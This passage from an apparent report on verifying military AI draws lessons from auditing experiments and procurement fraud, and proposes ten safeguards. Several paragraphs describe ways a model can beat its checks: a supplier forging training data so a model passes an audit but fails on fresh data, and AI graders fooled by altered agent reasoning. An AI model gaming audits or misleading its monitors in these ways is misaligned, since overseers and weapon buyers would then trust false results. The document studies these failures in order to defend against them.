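A buyer's score is also little evidence of how well weapons were tested in another country. Taipei Times (2021) reported that the 2020 assessment of Taiwan described its military purchases as extremely political and the United States as its main supplier. The assessment recommended a more transparent and competitive system. Better tendering in Taipei would help Taiwan get a fair price, but much of the evidence that an American weapon works comes from American ranges and suppliers, and a flaw in that evidence would not lower Taiwan's score.

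### South Korea's forgeries and China's purge

South Korea's forged certificates show why scandals are a poor guide to the quality of controls. The thousands of forged reports reflect badly on the suppliers, but they also show that someone in the state eventually detected the forgery. A country that never checks its certificates will have no such scandal, even if its suppliers forge just as many.

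Strong controls can expose more fraud, so a state that scores well on them may have more known cases, at least for a while. This makes it hard to test the index by counting cases. If well-scored states had more forgery scandals, that could mean either that the scores are wrong or that the controls work.

China's purge of its weapons buyers and missile officers raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, and official announcements about it differ from press reports. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for the Chinese armed forces, publicly asked for tips about procurement corruption dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, was by then defence minister.

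Li lost his post as defence minister that October. In June 2024 the state news agency, Xinhua, announced that the Communist Party had expelled him and his predecessor as minister, Wei Fenghe, a former commander of the missile force. Investigators had accused both men of taking bribes. They had also accused Li of paying bribes and corrupting the weapons sector. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine more senior officers, including the missile force's commander, Wang Houbin, over suspected crimes involving very large sums. Three months later it placed Zhang Youxia, the country's top-ranking general and Li's predecessor at the equipment department, under investigation.

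None of these announcements mentioned false test results or weapons that did not work. But Bloomberg, citing people familiar with American intelligence assessments, reported in January 2024 that some Chinese missiles held water instead of fuel and some silos had lids that would not open properly. If this is true, inspectors either missed the faults or passed equipment they knew was bad. However, the sources were anonymous and the assessments are secret. The claim about water also cannot apply to China's many solid-fuelled missiles.

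A low score for China would be consistent with the official charges, but it would be just as plausible if the purge had never happened. The questionnaire has an indicator for whether officials investigate corrupt suppliers "without undue political influence", but assessors would struggle to apply it to the purge. Chinese prosecutors work for the party, and the purge may be aimed at bribery, disloyalty or both. Outsiders can't tell which from the published charges, let alone judge whether a particular missile passed an honest test.

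### The index of arms companies

Transparency International also publishes a Defence Companies Index. The 2020 edition, released in February 2021, assessed 134 of the world's largest defence companies in 38 countries on their public commitments against corruption, such as policies on gifts, agents and whistleblowers. Nearly three-quarters showed little or no commitment.

The companies index has the same limitation as the one for governments. Assessors read what companies publish about themselves, and a firm can have an excellent policy on gifts and still report only the best of ten test runs. The index also covers mainly long-established manufacturers, because it lists companies with large arms sales. It includes Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but apparently not Palantir, Maven's main contractor, or Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons founded in 2017. The companies that build general-purpose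 AI models were not selling to armed forces on any scale at the time. The index therefore has no score for most of the new suppliers of military AI.

### What a band can tell a buyer about one test

A ministry in band A can still buy a weapon on bad evidence. Its officials may refuse every bribe but sincerely believe that a desert trial is enough to show that the weapon will work in snow. Its supplier may follow every rule and still choose a threshold that makes the test results look better. The index mainly covers bribery and the conditions that allow it, so these problems may not affect a state's score.

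A low band doesn't prove that a test was false either. Niger's score of 4 for procurement is a rating of its laws, records and oversight. If Niger's army fired 50 shells at a range and 48 exploded, a test report giving those figures would be accurate despite the low score.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much weight to give a state's risk band alongside direct evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of test reports are false in a low-risk state and 10 per cent in a high-risk one. Nobody has measured these rates, and the real difference may be larger or smaller. Suppose also that a supplier in the high-risk state reports that its recogniser finds 95 per cent of vehicles, and that the true rate is 80 per cent if the report is false.

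An outside tester now tries the software on 50 new pictures and passes it if it finds at least 45 of the vehicles. Software that really finds 95 per cent will pass about 96 per cent of the time, while software that finds 80 per cent will pass about 4.8 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the supplier's report was false is

(0.10 × 0.048) ÷ (0.10 × 0.048 + 0.90 × 0.962) ≈ 0.6 per cent

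The retest took one afternoon and cut the risk that the supplier's report was false from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The buyer now has more reason to trust this report than an unchecked report from the low-risk state. If software from the low-risk state fails the same retest, the chance that its supplier's report was false rises from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, despite the state's good band. The calculation assumes that the tester is honest and that the supplier has never seen the pictures.

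The bands could still help an auditor decide where to begin. On the same invented figures, 100 retests would cover about ten false reports in the high-risk state, compared with one in the low-risk state. The procurement score is more useful for this than the overall score, and the separate marks for question 67 are more useful still.

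## Do independent auditors report more honestly?

An outside retest of the recogniser is useful only if the tester reports the result truthfully. Buyers often try to ensure this by hiring a third party. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether that makes weapons testers honest, but economists have run one on auditors who measure air and water pollution at Indian factories.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

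In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

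Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. Sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

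Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a trial on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during the 2009 and 2010 audits. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the other 233 they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
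- In the second year the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare reports with rechecks in both groups.

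Under the old system, auditors' reports on soot were mostly false. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants met it, while the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where a plant passes without its reading looking suspiciously low.

| Second-year comparison | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
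|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far the auditors' pass rate exceeded the colleges' | 29 points | 5 points |
| All pollutants: average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new rules cut false passes by about four-fifths. A mismatch between the auditor's and the college's readings at a single plant proves little, because emissions change from day to day and the college measured later. If auditors reported honestly, the differences would fall in both directions, but under the old rules they were heavily skewed towards a pass.

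The auditors who joined the new scheme might have been better to begin with. The researchers could check this because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. This result is less certain when the researchers also allow for the colleges' readings, because chance alone would then produce a difference as large as the one they found about one time in eight.

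### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution showed no clear change. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations in that measure would be about 61 milligrams per litre, about twice the legal limit of 30.

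Yet the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 50 per cent over the limit. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings.

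### Why nobody can say which change mattered most

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no rechecks can pocket the money or share it with the plant. Rechecks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins business. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

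Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but did not jump at plants under the old rules. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised it, so something else may have changed at the same time. They also found tentative evidence that auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise recheck.

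Even at a recheck rate of 20 per cent, an auditor who invented many readings would probably have at least one of them rechecked. If the colleges chose each reading independently, the probability that none of *n* invented readings would be rechecked is 0.8ⁿ, or about 11 per cent for ten readings.

The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

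Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 copy only part of the design. They provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, but industries can also hire certified auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India. The rules leave fees to any guidelines that the central government may issue. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, with written reasons and a senior officer's approval, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. Officials could use that power to correct inaccurate audits, but also to suppress accurate ones.

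### Roads in Java

The Gujarat trial measured whether auditors reported truthfully. A larger body of research examines whether people behave differently when they expect to be audited.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to build roads with public money in 2003. Before construction began, 283 randomly chosen villages were told that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 per cent.

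Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They collected prices from local suppliers and asked villagers about wages to estimate what the road had cost, then compared that estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the lorry, so the team also built four short test roads without theft to measure normal losses.

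About 27.7 per cent of the reported spending was missing in villages without the audit threat, and 19.2 per cent in villages with it. Other analyses of the data put the reduction between about 5 and 9 percentage points, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. The engineers measured most of the roads before any auditor had visited, so the threat alone seems to have changed behaviour.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even when villages were certain to be audited. The auditors found faults in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without a receipt. These findings had some value, since villages with better paperwork tended to have less money missing. But they seldom proved theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted.

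Some of the corruption may also have moved into hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on audited roads than on others. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken thinks favouritism is more likely.

Villagers may also watch less closely when an official auditor is coming. Olken had invited more of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the invitations had a large effect, but only in villages without an audit. In weapons testing, outside scrutiny may have the opposite effect, if William LaPlante is right that the Pentagon test office keeps the services thorough.

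### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine accounts, building works and services paid for with federal money. The auditors win their jobs through a competitive examination, earn high salaries and work in teams. They cannot choose which projects to inspect. Headquarters publishes their findings online and sends them to prosecutors.

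The audit lottery sometimes selects the same town twice. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns that had already been audited with towns facing their first audit. Auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in the previously audited towns, and a past audit made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. The paper estimates that fear of legal penalties explains 72 per cent of the reduction, which is consistent with the condition that cheaters must expect to lose more than they gain.

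The researchers measured corruption by counting the serious irregularities that auditors recorded. The count would also fall if mayors had just learned to hide theft better, but the researchers looked for signs of this and found none. They also found no reduction in mismanagement, such as badly stored medical supplies, so audits may discourage mayors from stealing without improving how towns are run.

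In another Brazilian experiment, the comptroller told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5 to 25 per cent. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases by about 10.

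The same threat had no detectable effect on public health services, although patients complained of doctors being absent and clinics being closed during opening hours. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Purchasing officials could face fines or prison, while health workers risked at most their jobs. Purchases also leave documents at each step, but if patients say a clinic was shut and its staff say it was open, an auditor who arrives months later can't tell who is right. *Monitoring and Delivering* (Kömel, 2023) did find that the audits reduced the dropout rate in municipal schools by 0.37 percentage points, or about a tenth, but did little for other services.

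Audits can also push officials towards procedures that get less scrutiny. In Chile, auditors made more than twice as many checks on a public auction as on a comparable direct purchase, and found twice as many infractions. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that agencies used auctions less after being audited, though auctions are the more open method. Staff at the Pentagon test office had a similar worry about the rapid acquisition pathway.

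### Certifiers who skipped the tests

South Korea's nuclear industry used state-designated outside laboratories to certify reactor parts. In May 2013 the nuclear safety commission found that three reactors had substandard control cables with forged certificates, and the reactors shut down at once. A later government inspection found seven more forged certificates, from four suppliers. It also found that six of the designated certifiers had not tested parts properly, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. The energy ministry said they had skipped a required second test and fabricated results.

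The ministry said the parts in the later case were related to safety, but that operators could replace them without stopping the reactors. The six certifiers faced suspensions of up to three months, a light penalty when a laboratory can save the cost of a test each time it fabricates a result. Eco-Business does not report who chose or paid the laboratories for each job, so we can't tell whether that arrangement caused the fraud. Official designation did not prevent the fraud, and the ministry learned of it by inspecting the certifiers themselves.

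### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid the people who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and they reported to its managers. Delegation differs from third-party auditing, but it created a similar conflict of interest, because an employee who delayed the aircraft would be acting against their employer's commercial interests.

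The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A U.S. House committee later found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety problems and had not told the agency.

Delegation was only part of the failure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury acquitted one of them the following year. The officials they misled, who set the requirements for pilot training, were FAA employees paid by the government, but they still relied on what Boeing told them.

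### From smokestacks to weapons

The Gujarat auditors, the Korean laboratories and the Boeing employees all had official approval. In Gujarat, the only one of these cases studied by experiment, approved firms reported more truthfully once somebody other than the companies they audited selected them, paid them and rechecked their work. Those arrangements appear to matter more than the label "third party". The Korean and American cases fit that conclusion but are weaker evidence, because laboratories and delegates who do honest work seldom make the news.

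A defence ministry would struggle to copy the whole arrangement. Gujarat's regulator did not own the factories or need them to pass, whereas a defence ministry wants the weapon it is testing. Paying evaluators from a central fund in the ministry would end their dependence on the supplier but not on the buyer. The Pentagon test office's separate budget line did not protect it from the cuts of 2025. Brazil's auditors faced a milder version of this problem. The number of audit lotteries varied with the federal budget, from seven in some years to one in others.

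Random assignment also needs enough people to choose from. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two Gujarat regions, and more volunteered for the new scheme than the researchers could use. A country may have only a handful of people with the clearance and knowledge to judge a radar jammer, and several of them may once have worked for its maker. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. Weapons evaluators need that time too, but a longer assignment also gives them more time to befriend the programme's staff.

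Rechecks would catch fewer cheats in weapons testing than in smoke testing, because there are fewer weapons to recheck than smoke readings. A recheck rate of 20 per cent would have covered about two of the Pentagon test office's 11 verdicts on effectiveness in fiscal 2025. At that rate, an evaluator who judged two weapons in a year would have a 64 per cent chance of avoiding any recheck.

Keeping audit findings secret removes some of the pressure that made audits work elsewhere. The Indonesian auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In Brazil, Avis and colleagues found that an audit also reduced corruption in neighbouring towns that had local media, where mayors were more likely to hear about it. A secret report on a drone can still damage a career inside the ministry, but it won't embarrass the supplier in front of other customers or warn other suppliers.

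A weapon's performance is also harder to measure than smoke. If two honest testers each show the recogniser a different set of 50 pictures of vehicles, and it finds 80 per cent on average, their results will differ by eight or more vehicles about 6 per cent of the time. A gap of that size therefore wouldn't prove that either tester had cheated. The Gujarat researchers could see a pattern because they had more than 1,000 pairs of readings, while a weapon may have only one trial and one recheck. Rerunning the same software on the same pictures avoids this problem, but only for the part of the test that a computer can repeat.

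The final judgement on a weapon is even harder to recheck, because no instrument measures whether soldiers can fight with it. Two honest evaluators can watch the same exercise and disagree about whether the crew ignored the recogniser because of its false alarms or because nobody had trained them properly. A dishonest evaluator could defend a lenient verdict as an honest difference of opinion, much as the staff of a Brazilian clinic could insist that it had been open.

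## What would independent verification of military AI need?

Independent verification means a check by people whom neither the supplier nor the programme office can appoint, pay, dismiss or silence. Military AI needs the separation that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful, but it also needs further safeguards, because a supplier can change its software overnight and a ministry can keep a weapon's faults secret. The failures in defence procurement point to ten requirements. Some would be expensive, while others would take little more than keeping written records.

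### An evaluator with its own money and powers

The director of the evaluating body needs a fixed term and a budget that the defence minister cannot cut unilaterally. The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed that a separate budget line is not enough, so the law would also have to set a minimum staffing level or let the director set it.

Private auditors need further rules on fees and careers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. People who move between industry and auditing would have to wait before starting the new job.

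This independence costs money, and evaluators outside a programme take longer to understand it. But the Army has spent eight years and an estimated $1.8 billion on a programme to give soldiers headsets. That money would have funded the test office for nearly five years at its cost before the cuts. The programme produced nearly 10,000 headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, according to a summary of GAO's findings by the website Legis1. Nobody can know whether a stronger evaluator would have stopped production in time.

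The evaluator also needs a legal right to the supplier's raw data. A government has to write that right into the contract to avoid the Pentagon's position with the F-35. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI by four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked, but all four agreed to start. Suppliers will probably charge more for a contract that opens their records.

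A right to data is of limited use if the weapon is used in war before anyone has studied the data. American law bars full-rate production until the test office has reported. A stronger law would also delay fielding until then, unless a named minister signed an override and sent the reasons to the legislature. An overcautious evaluator could hold back a weapon that soldiers need, but the override would limit that harm and record who took the risk.

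### A test that the supplier cannot shape

Before a trial, the evaluator should write down the pass mark, the recogniser's threshold, the number of cases and the permitted reasons for excluding data, then deposit the document outside the programme. With such a document, reviewers would have seen at once that questions had been dropped from the V-22's evaluation, and could have checked whether TRW decided in advance which signals to exclude. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be free to set their own measures instead of confirming the company's.

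Criteria can turn out to be unsuitable, for example if the enemy repaints its vehicles a week before the trial. The evaluator could then amend them, as long as the old version, the date and the reason stay on file. Writing all this down takes days rather than months. It may also save time, since Kapusta and colleagues expect their assurance framework to speed up fielding mainly through clear and consistent requirements.

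The evaluator should also keep the test pictures on its own computers and run the supplier's software there. This would prevent the trick used with the South Korean vests, whose maker knew where the shots would land. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined audits in which a supplier proves its model's score mathematically while keeping the model secret, and showed how badly such an audit can fail without held-out data.

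The researchers acted as a dishonest supplier that knew the audit data in advance. By forging the training data, they produced a model that scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The mathematical proof that the model had passed was valid, but the result was misleading because the supplier had already seen the audit data. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks, though some gave too little detail for a firm verdict. The researchers propose testing on data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means that the supplier must hand over a final version first.

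An evaluator can also run out of held-out data. One that has 3,000 pictures and uses 500 new ones for each test will have none left after six tests.

### Proof that the drone carries the tested software

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. If the hash of the software on a drone matches the hash of the software tested in the trial, the two files are almost certainly identical.

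Comparing the hash of the delivered software with the hash of the tested version would catch a supplier that retrained the recogniser after the trial and delivered the new version under the old certificate. If the buyer holds the software, a mechanic can compare the two hashes in seconds. But the mechanic has to compute the delivered version's hash from the drone's memory, since a dishonest supplier could program the drone to display the expected one. Every legitimate software fix also changes the hash, so officials need a rule for deciding which fixes require a new trial.

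The check is much harder when the supplier runs the model on its own servers, as companies often do with large language models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for that case, which uses a sealed section of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and the supplier loads an encrypted model. The machine then runs the test and signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. A user can later get proof that an answer came from the tested model.

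The researchers tried this with a small language model on three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments such models read and write) cost $5.80 in the sealed section and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The sealed section also took about 100 times as long. Running without the graphics chip multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the sealing roughly doubled it again. With suitable graphics chips, the researchers expect the total overhead to fall to about five times.

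They also had to compress the model to fit it in the secure hardware. The compressed version got 51.4 per cent of the questions right on one test, against 58.9 per cent for the fuller version, partly because of the compression. A certificate for the compressed model would therefore be weak evidence about the full one. Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon.

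*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running larger models entirely inside sealed hardware as impractical because of limits on memory and speed. Another approach is to prove mathematically that a given model produced a given answer. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof can take hundreds of seconds per answer, but checking a random sample of the calculation takes milliseconds. The sample gives a weaker guarantee because it relies on statistical differences between models. All of these methods show only which model was tested, not whether it is any good.

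### A full log and a lottery of retests

A computer under the evaluator's control should automatically record every run, with its inputs, answers, settings and software hash. A supplier could then no longer run a test ten times and report only the best score. For AI agents, Richard and colleagues describe tools that also record each call to the model, each result from another program and each document the agent retrieves. Evaluators can later replay the run using the recorded responses. A successful replay shows that they can reproduce the recorded set-up, but it does not show how the whole system will behave in the field.

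Evaluators may be tempted to have another AI system read long logs. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of AI graders by up to 90 per cent. They would use such graders to explore and sort the records, not to certify a system. Logs also cost money to store and to protect from enemies, who could exploit a complete list of a weapon's failures.

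Somebody outside the original test team should then repeat some of the tests, and a lottery should decide which. Suppose that 5 per cent of reported results are false and that a retest always recognises a false one. The chance that 59 random retests find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95 per cent

If a share *f* of the results is false and a retest recognises a false result with probability *d*, the chance that *n* retests catch at least one is

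1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

| False results | Chance that a retest recognises one | Retests for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 5% | 80% | 74 |
| 5% | 50% | 119 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |

The most important factor in retesting is the chance that the software will recognise the test pictures. If it has memorised them, it will pass again however many times the test is repeated.

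Retests also raise false alarms. A recogniser that truly finds 95 per cent of vehicles will find fewer than 45 out of 50 about 4 per cent of the time. Among 59 retests, about three would concern false results, and about two honest suppliers would fail by bad luck. A second retest on fresh pictures would clear nearly all the honest ones, so a single failure should prompt an inquiry but not decide its outcome.

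Retesting one result from each of 59 of the 173 programmes on the Pentagon test office's list would give every supplier a 34 per cent chance of a recheck. In the earlier invented case, that would deter the recogniser's supplier only if punishment followed quickly. Cheating stopped being profitable there at a 22 per cent chance of a recheck, but the threshold rose to 38 per cent if the sanction came eight years late.

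Few ministries could afford to repeat 59 field trials with soldiers, decoys and snow, so most retests would have to focus on the software and leave the soldiers' part in the trials unchecked.

### Dissent, publication and an expiry date

Warnings about the Ajax vehicle became weaker as they passed up to the people who could have stopped the trials. To prevent this, an evaluator who disagrees with a report should be able to attach a signed dissent that goes to everyone who receives the report. A supplier's engineers also need a way to reach the evaluator without going through their employer, and legal protection if they use it. Brundage and colleagues recommend such protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. Some dissenters will be mistaken or resentful, and answering them takes time. The supplier should have a chance to correct factual errors in the report but no say in its conclusions.

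An unclassified summary of each test should reach the public by a fixed date, with a copy in the legislature's library. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon had withdrawn such reports from public view. A library copy would have remained available. The public also needs a list of systems so that it can tell when a summary is missing. GAO pointed out in April that most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon does not have to. The summary has to leave out some details because publishing them may help an enemy.

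Evidence about a system that changes should also expire. It could lapse on a set date, or earlier if the supplier retrains the model or the army moves the system from desert to snow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Checking the model's hash would reveal a new model, but not a change in the agent's behaviour caused by its memory. Richard and colleagues describe detecting such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the agent as tested and giving it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. If the two agents' decisions diverge, the original test results may no longer apply.

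Putting expiry dates on test certificates means more testing. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would need at least four rounds of testing a year. A weapon should not switch off in battle because its certificate has lapsed, but the lapse could limit how troops may use it until a named official signs a short extension.

### Would the delay cost lives?

Troops go without a weapon while it is being tested. Suppose a tool for spotting ambushes would save two lives a month and a thorough trial takes three months. The delay would then lead to six deaths that the tool would have prevented, so the trial is worthwhile only if it prevents more than six others.

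Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100 people, and that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. On average the trial prevents

0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8 deaths

and the delay is justified. If the chance of a fault is only 5 per cent, the trial prevents four deaths, and the army should field the tool at once. Hegseth's preference for speed is therefore reasonable for tools that save many lives and are unlikely to fail badly. But it takes some testing to tell a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one.

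The Pentagon's delays are growing. In June 2025, 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. But in its December 2025 audit, GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because tests often reveal trouble that began years earlier, when officials approved a programme on optimistic assumptions, including about how well it would do in tests.

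GAO wants testers to be involved earlier, to test small improvements repeatedly with regular comments from users, and to use digital twins, which are computer models that mirror the real weapon. Pentagon policy for software and urgent purchases already contained some of these practices, but the policies for major programmes and the rapid acquisition pathway, which account for most spending on new weapons, largely did not. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one.

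Later evidence supports GAO's view that haste at the start can cause delay. GAO found in 2026 that, since 2018, nine programmes had entered the rapid pathway with several immature technologies and made limited progress in developing them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the Pentagon's removal of old barriers to AI but report that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The Pentagon missed the deadline even though the Barrier Removal Board could waive many testing rules, which suggests that those rules were not the only obstacle. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that soldiers learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

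GAO took its preferred practices from leading companies, whose products seldom face an enemy trying to defeat them. Early involvement can also make testers less independent, because someone who has spent three years helping to improve the recogniser may find it hard to fail it. One team could therefore advise during development, and a separate team could give the final verdict using its own test pictures.

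Many of the ten requirements barely affect the schedule. Recording a hash, keeping a log and writing down a pass mark take hours or days. Collecting new pictures and waiting for a field trial take much longer. In an emergency, a minister could override the wait for a limited period, such as 90 days, while the trial goes ahead.

### Who may see the secrets?

An enemy who reads a full test report on the recogniser learns how to hide from it. Governments therefore have good reason to limit who sees the evidence, but they can do so without letting the programme office check its own work.

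Evaluators with security clearance can see the most. The Pentagon test office uses such evaluators, although in June 2026 GAO asked whether the office needed more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. But the government that wants the weapon usually also grants the clearance. Even an evaluator with a fixed term and a safe budget could lose access to the data if the clearance were withdrawn, unless somebody outside the ministry could review that decision.

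A ministry has less control over auditors who work for the legislature. These auditors can sometimes see secret information. GAO, for example, used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose the Pentagon purchases for its April audit. But they may still lack the means to check the science, as GAO did in the missile-defence inquiry.

A classified annex can give ministers and legislators the sensitive details while the public reads the verdict. Officials have an incentive to put embarrassing findings in the annex too. The law could limit this by listing what must stay public, such as whether the system passed, how many runs the evaluator made, and the hash of the tested software, which does not reveal how the software works.

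These arrangements compensate for one another's weaknesses. Cleared evaluators could run the tests, legislative auditors could check a small random sample with borrowed engineers, and the annex could hold the details. Sealed hardware may eventually help too, because it lets an auditor test a model without seeing its workings.

### How current proposals compare

GAO's June letter raised three questions, which it called "considerations", and left them for Congress to answer. One was whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee rapid-pathway, classified and other smaller programmes. The others were about staffing authority and about data storage and workspace.

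Brundage and colleagues make a broader proposal to audit the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their plan has four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which is what a buyer who fears falsification most wants. But the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require such audits when they buy AI, with especially strict terms for defence. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the plan.

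The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have promised much less. Basu summed up its terms as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). On 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

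*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. The controls aim, among other things, to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which has little to do with whether a recogniser can tell a lorry from a tank. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, is not among the six companies. In September the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

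| Requirement | GAO's considerations | Brundage and colleagues | Six companies' dated pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside appointment and funding | Partly: authority over staffing | Partly: disclosure, waiting periods, a search for other ways to pay | No: the company hires the auditor |
| Access to data and power to delay | Partly: a data store and secure workspace | Access, but the main principles include no power to delay | No |
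| Criteria fixed beforehand | No | Partly: auditors can set the criteria | No |
| Held-out data | No | Partly: protection against gaming | No |
| Same version tested and fielded | No | Partly: monitoring for changes | No |
| Every run logged | Partly: the data store | Partly: traceable procedures | No |
| Random retests | No | Partly: a body to oversee auditors | No |
| Protected dissent | No | Partly: legal protection for good-faith auditing | No |
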